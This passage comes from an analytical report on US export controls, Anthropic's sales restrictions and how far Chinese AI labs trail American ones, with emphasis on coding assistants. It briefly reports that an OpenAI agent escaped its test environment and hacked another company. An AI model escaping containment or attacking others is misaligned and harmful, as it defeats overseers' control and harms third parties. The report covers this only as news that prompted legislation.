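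Legion called the harm "existential", which seems exaggerated because the public had been able to use Fable for only three days and Legion could still use every earlier Claude model. Legion's argument about Commerce's powers does not depend on the size of the harm, but Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit began. The court then probably had little left to decide, since American courts generally dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone. No known ruling has settled whether using a hosted model is an export, so the government could send another such letter on the same theory.

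### The November rule on rented chips

An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of the gap that renting had left in US chip controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

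The rule covers shipments of chips to data centers, not the renting itself. A seller needs a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. The rule applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. As under Anthropic's sales policy, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. The rule also avoids the legal doubt about remote use, because shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export.

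Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Reflection pretrained Beam on about eight times as many chips, and its chips were faster. A data center can therefore exceed the threshold well before it has enough chips for a leading lab's main training run.

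The rule adds together the chips of data centers that share work over a network, so splitting the work between buildings does not avoid the rule. It also applies to chips bought for another purpose if their owner later decides to use them to serve Chinese customers. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that BIS made several contestable assertions about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal.

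BIS also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

None of this governs coding assistants. The license requirement falls on whoever ships or transfers the chips, and depends on how much processing power a data center provides to Chinese companies. Anthropic can answer an engineer's request on chips already installed in the United States, without anyone exporting a chip. Even in a foreign data center, a few hundred engineers using an assistant would probably need far fewer than 760 chips.

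The rule could still affect a lab's substitute for an American assistant. A Chinese lab that lost Claude might run Kimi K3 on rented servers abroad. Those servers alone could stay below the threshold, but if the lab already rented a large cluster for training, they would need a license too.

### Bills in Congress

The US Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote use by adding "remote access" to the activities the government can control under the export statute, alongside exports and transfers. The act defines the term as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US export jurisdiction from a different location. The commerce secretary must also determine that using the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

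Rented chips easily fit that definition, and a hosted model probably does too if its weights or software count as an item under the export statute. Under the bill, the government would no longer have to argue that sending someone an answer releases the underlying technology. It would have to tell the responsible congressional committees about planned regulations on remote access, but wouldn't need their approval. Critics of the June letter cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks this power, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power that Commerce already had.

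The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August. A companion bill from Senator David McCormick has been in the same committee since December 2025. The wide margin in the House suggests the idea is not very controversial, though the bill may be less urgent now that the November rule covers much of the rented computing abroad.

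Another bill directly concerns models that are already running. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked another company. The sponsors were worried about AI systems getting out of control, not about foreign customers, but an order to switch off a model would cut off its foreign users along with everyone else.

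Chip controls are closer to becoming law. By 8 December, the House's annual defense bill included the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which would limit exports of chips or the machines that make them. Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

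### Speed, precision, notice and remedy

For a lab that relies on an American assistant, these instruments differ mainly in how much time they leave to prepare.

| Instrument | Speed | Precision | Notice to users | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company sales policy | Immediate once the company identifies an account | Aimed at Chinese-controlled firms, but misses those that hide their ownership | The policy is public; an account may close without warning | Whatever the contract allows |
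| Is-informed letter | Same day | Named two models and only foreigners, but shut out all users | None | The supplier can seek a license; users can sue |
| Informal request to a supplier | Before a model's release | Only vetted customers get the model | Little or none | No formal one |
| Published export rule | Months or more to prepare | Uses a computing threshold and the location of headquarters | Publication; 90 days for existing data centers in the November rule | License applications and public comments |
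| Act of Congress | Often more than a year | Depends on the regulations that follow | Public debate | Courts |

Foreign users have the weakest remedy against a letter. Only Anthropic received the June letter, and users could not apply for a license on its behalf. Woodward and Rogoyski note that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy either. Suing is also difficult, because the export statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a government agency in court. A plaintiff has to make a harder argument, such as Legion's claim that Commerce exceeded its legal powers.

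Published rules also draw legal objections, but a lab can use the months before a rule takes effect to test a substitute and rewrite its scripts. Labs had no such chance on 12 June, when users lost Fable within hours. To protect itself against a letter, a lab has to keep a tested substitute ready all the time.

The June letter's imprecision also hurt the government, because it shut out American customers too. Rozenshtein expected both sides to want a quick settlement, partly because a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. If suppliers learn to verify their users' nationality, a future letter could cut off only foreigners. The government would have less reason to lift that ban as quickly as the June one, which lasted 19 days.

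## Whether closing access holds a rival back or speeds up its substitutes

Commerce lifted its June order within three weeks, but Anthropic still bans Chinese-controlled companies and wants tighter restrictions. Anthropic argues for them in its policy paper *2028* (2026), published that May. It sells the product concerned and competes with the labs it wants to restrict, so a ban would lose it some customers but also slow its rivals.

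Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using American models in two ways. They distill them, and they use them "as tools to accelerate their own AI R&D". For coding assistants, the case for restriction rests on four claims:

1. Rival model-builders gain a lot from American assistants.
2. Restrictions reduce how much they use them.
3. The substitutes are worse, and will stay worse.
4. The harm to the rival is worth more than the restriction costs the seller and its country.

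### How much a rival gains

Anthropic does not estimate how much Chinese labs gain from using its models as research tools. It describes one future in which Chinese labs have almost caught up by 2028, and lists this use as one cause, along with distillation, rented chips and weak controls on chipmaking equipment. Its proposals on model access mostly concern distillation. It wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and American labs to share information about them. It proposes nothing specific to stop engineers from using Claude for tasks such as debugging a training script.

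By the earlier estimates, a lab that has to use a substitute two thirds as fast at coding takes 3% to 13% longer to make the same progress, so it loses between 11 days and six weeks of progress a year. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by cutting off both chips and models. At these rates, the loss of coding assistants would account for only a small part of that lead.

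The gain from access could grow. Anthropic expects models to do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats this prospect as central to the debate over American technology controls. Losing access to an assistant would set a lab back more if the assistant sped up research judgement as well as coding. But Anthropic also argues that finding better methods takes a great deal of compute, which would limit the gain for a lab short of chips.

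### Whether restrictions reduce use

Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), where it acknowledged that Chinese companies continued to use its services, for example through foreign subsidiaries. They were still doing so in mid-2026, and individual developers could also buy access from resellers. In its October 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic concedes that third parties have got around its controls, according to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026).

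History gives some reason to expect this. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that controls on intangible goods such as software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical ones. Even physical goods got through during the Cold War, when the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee, CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts how the Soviet Union evaded the restrictions through smuggling, espionage and shipments via third countries. The Soviet Union still fell behind because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained, a weakness that China does not seem to share.

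However, a hosted model is easier to control than a smuggled machine or a copied program. A barred lab that obtains a Claude account has to keep avoiding detection, because Anthropic can close the account in the middle of a project, whereas a factory that obtained a banned machine tool in 1985 could use it for years.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to Yuan (2026), *Claude封号简史* ("A short history of Claude bans"). Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000. These figures are worldwide, so they don't show how many of the banned users were Chinese or how many built models. Yuan also found many users in mainland China whose accounts had worked for years. One had a computer set to Shanghai time and had let Claude record that he lived in mainland China, yet all three of his accounts still worked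 in October.

Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September, according to a newsletter by Parekh (2026, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*) that draws on The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. In October, Anthropic described a detection system that it said wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of requests. The company had closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began. The same month, users in Hong Kong and Russia reported losing access to Claude, according to the Russian site RB.RU (Cherkesova, *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude*).

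These measures probably work better against distillation than against ordinary coding. A lab that collects a million answers leaves a pattern, but an engineer fixing a data filter looks much like any other programmer. To find that engineer, Anthropic has to know who its customers are. It began checking some users' identity documents in April, and an updated policy took effect on 12 November.

The early results were mixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes a subscriber whose Chinese passport passed the check but who later lost access. Another passed on 31 October, then faced a second review on 12 November and lost the account. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports. The policy depends on where users live and who owns their company, and a passport shows neither, so the mixed results are not necessarily a failure of enforcement.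 Anthropic had not published how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed as a result.

There is no good evidence yet that model-builders in China use Claude less than they did in the spring. Enforcement that some users evade could still reduce their reliance on it, because a manager cannot plan a project around accounts that may disappear. Chinese researchers also told The Information that the newest American models give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious. If they are right, a lab could keep its access and still lose much of the benefit.

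### The Claude Code dispute of July 2026

The Chinese side initiated the clearest break between a Chinese company and an American assistant, when relations were already bad. On 10 June, Anthropic had accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. Alibaba denied the accusation.

On 30 June, a Reddit user took Claude Code apart and found hidden code that flagged users who appeared to be in China or connected to a Chinese AI lab. The code had been included since a version released on 2 April without being mentioned in the release notes, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026). Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar called it an experiment to counter resale and distillation, and said the team had been "meaning to take this down for a while". On 1 July, Anthropic approved the change removing it.

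By 3 July, Alibaba had told its employees that Claude Code carried back-door risks and was now on its list of high-risk software. It gave them until 10 July to stop using it. On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry oversees, warned of a security "back door" that could send users' locations and identities to remote servers without their consent. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that its policy had never allowed people in China to use the product.

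Alibaba's managers gave up Claude Code after learning that Anthropic was watching for users like them, though Anthropic had not cut Alibaba off that week. Farrell and Newman described two powers, the power to watch users and the power to cut them off. Here, using the first undermined the second, because Anthropic has less to threaten Alibaba's engineers with once they stop using Claude Code.

Not all other companies followed. On 3 July, the Zhihu poster whose account Ding translated predicted that every mainstream Chinese technology company would ban Claude Code by the following Monday. Ding noted in ChinAI later that month that this had not happened. Cai Peng, a cybersecurity lawyer in Beijing, made a more cautious forecast, telling the *South China Morning Post* that he expected more Chinese companies to abandon foreign AI tools.

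### Trae, Qoder, CodeBuddy and ZCode

Developers who left Claude Code had several domestic tools to choose from. The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door* describes the main ones:

| Tool | Company | Models it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Trae | ByteDance | Doubao and DeepSeek in the Chinese version, plus models that users connect |
| Qoder | Alibaba | Includes models that users connect |
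| CodeBuddy | Tencent | Tencent's Hunyuan, and DeepSeek |
| ZCode | Z.ai | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with the option to switch to OpenAI's and Google's models |

All four are agents that write and test code, as Claude Code does, and all existed before the dispute. ByteDance says Trae had more than 6 million registered users at the end of 2025, of whom 1.6 million used it in a given month. Z.ai's CodeGeeX, one of China's earliest coding assistants, is even older. American restrictions and the July dispute may have brought these tools more users, but the companies had their own reasons to build them.

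Developers who switch to a Chinese tool may still use American models. A developer using ZCode can hand part of a project to an OpenAI or Google model, so counting that person as a user of a Chinese assistant would overstate how far China has moved away from American models.

The Next Web judged that the Chinese alternatives were "no longer obviously worse", but offered no test results. The model tests described earlier suggest that a lab would lose little performance by replacing an OpenAI model with a Chinese one, but would lose more by replacing the best Claude model. None of those tests covers Hunyuan or Doubao, so they show little about how well CodeBuddy or Trae performs when it runs on its own company's model.

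### Whether the substitutes stay worse

The Zhihu poster also gave a reason to expect Chinese tools to improve. A ban would force programmers to use their own employers' tools, and any tool gets better with enough users and steady feedback. Alibaba's engineers could be especially valuable users, because they know what they miss about Claude Code and work for the company that can add it to its own tool.

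Feedback of this kind should help most with the harness, where engineers can fix a confusing command or a badly handled error in days. It helps less with the model, which accounts for most of the difference in performance. The company can train the model on its engineers' sessions, but it also needs chips. After the November rule on rented chips, Tencent warned that less computing power could delay a future generation of Hunyuan, the model behind CodeBuddy (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). The same rule gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips, but one analyst told Kok, Yew and Ng that Chinese buyers already faced waits of more than a year for the latest domestic ones.

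Restrictions on model outputs could also slow the substitutes down. According to Parekh, DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally in October that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen from between three and six months to nine if distillation became impossible. The estimate reached the public thirdhand and has little to do with using Claude to write code. But the researchers would know, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American restrictions in a private discussion. They were also more pessimistic about Chinese labs than Lambert, who thinks distillation is not crucial to the labs' post-training.

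Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Lawfare* that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading. They may be right, but a restriction that only delays the spread can still be useful. A substitute can also improve every month and remain just as far behind if American models improve at the same pace.

Suppose a ban initially makes a lab's projects take 6% longer, as for the better-supplied lab in the earlier example, and the substitute then catches up with Claude steadily over two years. The average slowdown is 3%, so the lab loses about three weeks. If the ban prompts companies to improve the substitute twice as fast, it catches up in one year and the lab loses about 11 days. That halves the loss, but the lab is still worse off than if it had kept Claude.

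A ban backfires only if it does more than make the substitute improve faster. The improved substitute could win customers in other countries, whose payments would then help a Chinese company build better models. The United States could also lose the ability to threaten a cutoff later, when the threat might matter more. A lab that still depends on Claude in 2028 could suddenly lose a great deal if it were cut off, but one that has spent two years on Qoder would lose almost nothing.

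### Two years or ten

Whether to restrict access now depends partly on how soon AI will change the balance of power between countries. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and thinks the United States has little time to secure its lead. On this timetable, even a small delay for Chinese labs could be valuable, and it would not matter much if China had excellent coding assistants in 2033.

Ding attacked this timetable in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, pointing out that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected such AI in 2026 or 2027. His main argument, however, is that new technologies spread slowly. In his research on more than ten general-purpose technologies, including electricity, they took decades to change economies and armies. If AI spreads as slowly, the early advantage from a restriction matters less relative to a permanent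 loss of influence over China's suppliers. Ding is an academic and sells no AI model, though he has written a book on this theory.

Ding also criticized Anthropic for considering only two futures, one led by the United States and one by authoritarian governments. He doubts that there are separate American and Chinese technologies to compete. For example, Perplexity, an American company, has let its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

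Ding's argument about slow spread is weaker for coding assistants than for most uses of AI. An army has to retrain its soldiers and replace equipment before it benefits from a new technology. A model-building lab may have a few hundred engineers who already use assistants every day, and can benefit from a better one within weeks. Ding does discuss AI that helps to build AI, citing an OpenAI team that built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time, its three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. The example suggests that even a small team has to change how it works, but can do so quickly. One reader objected that Ding had not taken seriously the chance that AI could rapidly improve itself.

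Ding worries most, though, that export controls encourage China to develop its own advanced chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began and is still far behind. That reply is weaker for coding assistants, and the risk may be greater than for chips, because several Chinese companies already have working substitutes, and some of the models behind them are close to the American ones.

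If coding assistants speed up work only as much as they do today, restricting Chinese labs' access to them would not have a very large effect, whether transformative AI arrives in two years or ten. Over two years, the labs would lose a few weeks or months of progress. Over ten, they would have plenty of time to improve their own tools. The argument for restriction becomes much stronger if assistants start to do most of the research themselves and Chinese labs don't have equally good ones by then.

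### What restriction costs the seller

Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November gives an idea of how much revenue the company could lose by closing access. Customers it found breaking its usage policies or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Revenue in that period was $33.2 billion, so these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The figure includes every kind of violation, and Anthropic does not expect to lose all of that business. Yuan assumes that Chinese users provided a considerable share of this revenue.

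Anthropic can afford to lose the whole amount, since its total revenue grew by more than that between the second and third quarters, and it may accept the lost sales to slow down competitors. In February 2025, Amodei told the podcast ChinaTalk that the company could supply models to China for work such as drug development while withholding them from military users. Selling a coding assistant that selectively would be hard, because the same skills are used to build a hospital's database and a model's training software.

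The June order harmed the United States in a different way. It affected customers in allied countries who had broken no rule, and showed them that they could lose an American product within hours. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* concludes that foreigners' resulting doubts about American suppliers are justified, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. According to The Next Web, some Asian start-ups launched alternatives to Anthropic's models partly because of the gap the order left. The start-ups could hardly have built these alternatives from nothing in 19 days, so the order probably helped them find customers rather than prompting them to start.

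A company rule aimed at Chinese-controlled firms therefore harms the United States less than a government order aimed at every foreigner. It gives a programmer in Canada or Japan little reason to look for another supplier, although it lets more Chinese users through.

### Limits from Beijing

Anthropic's prospectus warns that China may respond to American measures by limiting access to American models or demand for them. For coding assistants, such limits would mostly help enforce Anthropic's own restrictions, since the company does not officially sell them in China.

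Limiting exports would have wider effects. In July, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their most capable models, including unreleased ones. Its three sources described talks rather than a decision, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks China will have to accept, as the United States did in June, that some models will eventually become dangerous.

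Closing access to Chinese models would badly hurt the companies that make them. They won users around the world by letting anyone download their models, even though those models trailed the American ones by about seven months. Some American companies had switched to GLM-5.2 because it was nearly as good and much cheaper. If future versions became unavailable abroad, American suppliers would face less competition, and Washington could restrict its own models with less fear of driving foreign customers to China.

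## Whether foreign assistants narrow the gap with the frontier

By one estimate, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months. Other estimates range from two months to ten, partly because Chinese labs released strong models during 2026 and partly because researchers measured different things. All of these estimates are for labs that could still use American coding assistants, if only through resellers and foreign subsidiaries. Nobody has measured how far behind the same labs would be without those assistants.

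### Points, months and unreleased models

In points, the capability gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same index on the same day. In months, it is the time since the frontier first reached the score that the follower has now. If the frontier rises at a steady rate, one converts into the other:

$$\text{gap in months} = 12 \times \frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{points the frontier gains per year}}$$

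On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 3.5 points equals three months of progress. If the frontier speeds up, a gap that stays the same in points shrinks in months.

Outsiders can usually test only the models that companies have released. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), warned that the true gap might be widening because American labs had many unreleased models. Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. Anthropic announced it in April but gave it only to trusted cyber defenders, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The public got Fable 5,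 from the next generation of the same line, on 9 June. A Chinese lab three months behind the public frontier that May could therefore have been about five months behind the models Anthropic's own staff were using.

Chinese labs also have unreleased models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and must have used the model internally before the launch. If Chinese labs hold their models back for less time than American labs do, the gap between Chinese and American private models would be between three and five months.

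### Estimates of the current gap

The most recent estimate is three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models of different ages on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Five days after Moonshot's release, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, which scored 368 and left Kimi 31 points behind. (These points are on a different scale from Epoch's, so the rate of 14 a year doesn't apply to them.)

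Raschka compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons currently give nearly the same result because the best open model is Chinese. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Chinese companies also keep some models closed, but these don't seem much better than the open ones. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.2, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released the same day in April, scored 151.6.

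Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points between January and late May 2026. It generously counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model was significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. That is more consistent with the 8-point gap, which equals almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Raschka also required the follower to match the older model's score, so Raschka's three months should be compared with Epoch's six.

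Some of the difference is probably real progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap on Epoch's index had fallen to five points, or about four months, by 1 September. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that Chinese models' performance shortfall, which had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, fell to 6% in June. But Raschka's figure is also a snapshot from a month after a strong Chinese release, whereas Epoch's is an average over almost five months.

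Public benchmarks may make the gap with the frontier look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions labs cannot see. Epoch gives the same warning and thinks a plausible reason is that open-model builders work harder at raising their public scores. Zhang Chi, the former ByteDance researcher, described that kind of pressure, saying that each team leader was responsible for particular benchmarks and that poor results counted against people in their evaluations.

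### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity tests are closer to a coding assistant's job than most benchmarks, because the model has to understand unfamiliar code and often work through many steps. In October 2026, Epoch's Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performed about as well on these tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

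Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Barry's somewhat longer lag would be expected if open models had not yet fully matched that jump, although Epoch and AISI used different tests.

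In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 and found a bigger difference, reported in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark measured how far models got in building a working attack from each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step break-in that would take an expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed it once in ten attempts, and the two strongest models completed it six and seven times.

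The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. They ran only a few tests on K3 and did not convert the result into months. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain K3's weakness. Despite these limits, the results suggest that a Chinese model can be close on general benchmarks and still fall well behind on long, difficult technical work.

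But the lag can also be shorter in cybersecurity. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable in cybersecurity as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

### Whether the gap has narrowed since assistants arrived

The followers closed much of the gap before coding agents were widely used. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, combined four benchmarks for each period into one score. Llama 2, the leading open model of 2023, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, two months before Anthropic first released Claude Code, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5.

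Since then the lag has gone up and down. *How far behind are open models?* puts its lowest point around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Epoch found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than the four months of early 2026. AISI's cybersecurity results moved the other way. These figures don't show that assistants have closed the gap, but it might have grown without the assistants.

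### Why the gap might not grow

According to one argument, assistants keep the gap from growing because followers can use ones that are close to the frontier. These assistants speed up the followers' research at least as much as they speed up the leaders'.

This works only if both sides would otherwise improve at about the same pace. They roughly have over the past few years, since the followers could not have stayed three or four months behind if they had been improving much more slowly. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert called it surprising that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their makers have.

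Assistants probably speed up research, given METR's findings at Anthropic. It is less clear that followers get assistants as good as the leaders' own, or that followers benefit as much from using them.

### Anthropic's release pause

A follower with full access to Claude Code still works with an older model than Anthropic's staff do. In the spring of 2026, the lag was at least two months. At Epoch's rate, two months amount to about 2.3 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. An engineer could notice that difference, but it probably would not change what the two labs could attempt.

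The difference may now grow. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller-scale research continued. Customers can still use Fable 5.2 but will have to wait for its successors.

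Anthropic's own researchers face a shorter wait. For 14 days after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a first small step. If the release pause lasts three months, outside engineers will wait 90 days for a model that Anthropic's researchers can use after 14. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14 days are hopelessly inadequate as a safety measure. They would also do little to help a rival catch up, since the frontier moves only about half a point in that time.

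The delay to pretraining could help followers slightly more. If all of Anthropic's progress stopped for six weeks, a rival that kept up the usual pace would gain 1.6 points on it. But Anthropic's other research is continuing, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) also argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China.

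The pause's effect on a Chinese lab depends partly on what other suppliers do. If OpenAI and Google keep releasing new models, a lab can switch to those, though Chinese researchers have preferred Claude. If every American company held its models back for half a year, the best Chinese models might surpass the American models available to the public. American assistants would then be of little use to Chinese labs, which would have better tools of their own.

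If American companies stopped releasing models, the published figures would also become misleading. Raschka looks for the date when a public model first reached a given score, so Chinese labs could appear to catch up while the leaders' private models kept improving.

### China's shortage of compute

Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek, citing the *South China Morning Post*. Epoch estimates that the United States as a whole has about seven times as much as China. Lin was comparing individual labs, and a researcher who wants more chips has some reason to stress the shortage.

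He also said that OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts of compute into research on the next generation of models, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to meet daily demand from customers. National totals of compute don't show this difference. If one lab has ten times as much compute as another and uses half of it for research, while the smaller lab can spare only a fifth, the bigger lab has 25 times as much for research.

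Zhang Chi said ByteDance gave its fastest chips to the most important teams, such as pretraining and post-training. Other teams used Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. ByteDance also had Chinese chips, which some teams might consider for serving models. He did not think anyone in a hurry trained on them, because they were so hard to use fully.

A chip shortage slows each round of development. Zhang repeated a rumor that Google could complete a full round of pretraining and post-training in three months, while ByteDance probably needed six. If that is true, and both labs learn about as much from each round, Google learns twice as fast. Zhang thought slow iteration was the main reason the gap was growing. He also blamed weaker training software and poor data, which some companies tried to make up for with distillation.

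If the earlier illustration is even roughly right, giving both sides the same coding assistant would help the leaders more. In it, the assistant sped up the lab with more chips by a factor of 1.25 and the lab short of chips by a factor of 1.11.

Speakers at the Beijing conference estimated a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful. He thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese by then, but agreed that China first had to make better chips.

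### Learning from users

Zhang also thought American companies benefited from user feedback. People use their models for important work, the companies learn from the answers that users mark as good or bad, and the next model improves. Chinese models started out weaker, so few people trusted them with important work, and the companies got less useful data. Similarly, Lambert thinks closed labs could come to dominate open ones in at least one technical area, possibly by applying reinforcement learning directly to users' feedback. Access to American assistants may make this problem worse for China, since Chinese tools get no feedback from the work that researchers do with Claude Code.

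Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that China's shortage of chips, reliance on distillation and lack of user data make one another worse. It describes America's lead in coding agents as large and not visibly shrinking. But its reasons are almost the same as Zhang's, so it adds little independent evidence.

In April 2026, Zhang said students and colleagues around him shared his view that the gap was widening. He expected the leaders of Zhipu and MiniMax, which had both recently gone public, to disagree. Since then, the public measures have mostly moved against his view. By June, GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding. Zhang would presumably object to the rankings themselves, and results on private benchmarks give him some support.

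### What followers don't have to discover

Followers have a big advantage because they can see what worked. A leader may test ten ideas to find one that improves its model. If that idea becomes known, through a paper, a former employee or the behavior of the released model, a follower can start with it and skip most of the failures. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained them. DeepSeek released R1 the following January, 130 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count.

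This also changes how much a follower gains from an assistant. The lab short of chips spent 15% of its time on coding, 70% waiting for compute and 15% on judgement. Suppose it knows enough about what works to halve the waiting and the judgement, but still has to write all the code. The project then takes 15 + 35 + 7.5 = 57.5% of the original time. If an assistant makes the coding three times faster, that falls to 47.5%. The assistant therefore speeds up the project 1.21 times, compared with 1.11 times without that knowledge, and this is close to the better-supplied lab's 1.25. The gain is smaller if the lab also avoids writing code for the experiments it skips.

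Current assistants may suit followers in another way. When Epoch tried recent models on research tasks, one complaint was that they reused existing ideas. That is a serious weakness for a lab looking for a new method, but it matters less to a lab trying to reproduce a method it already knows about.

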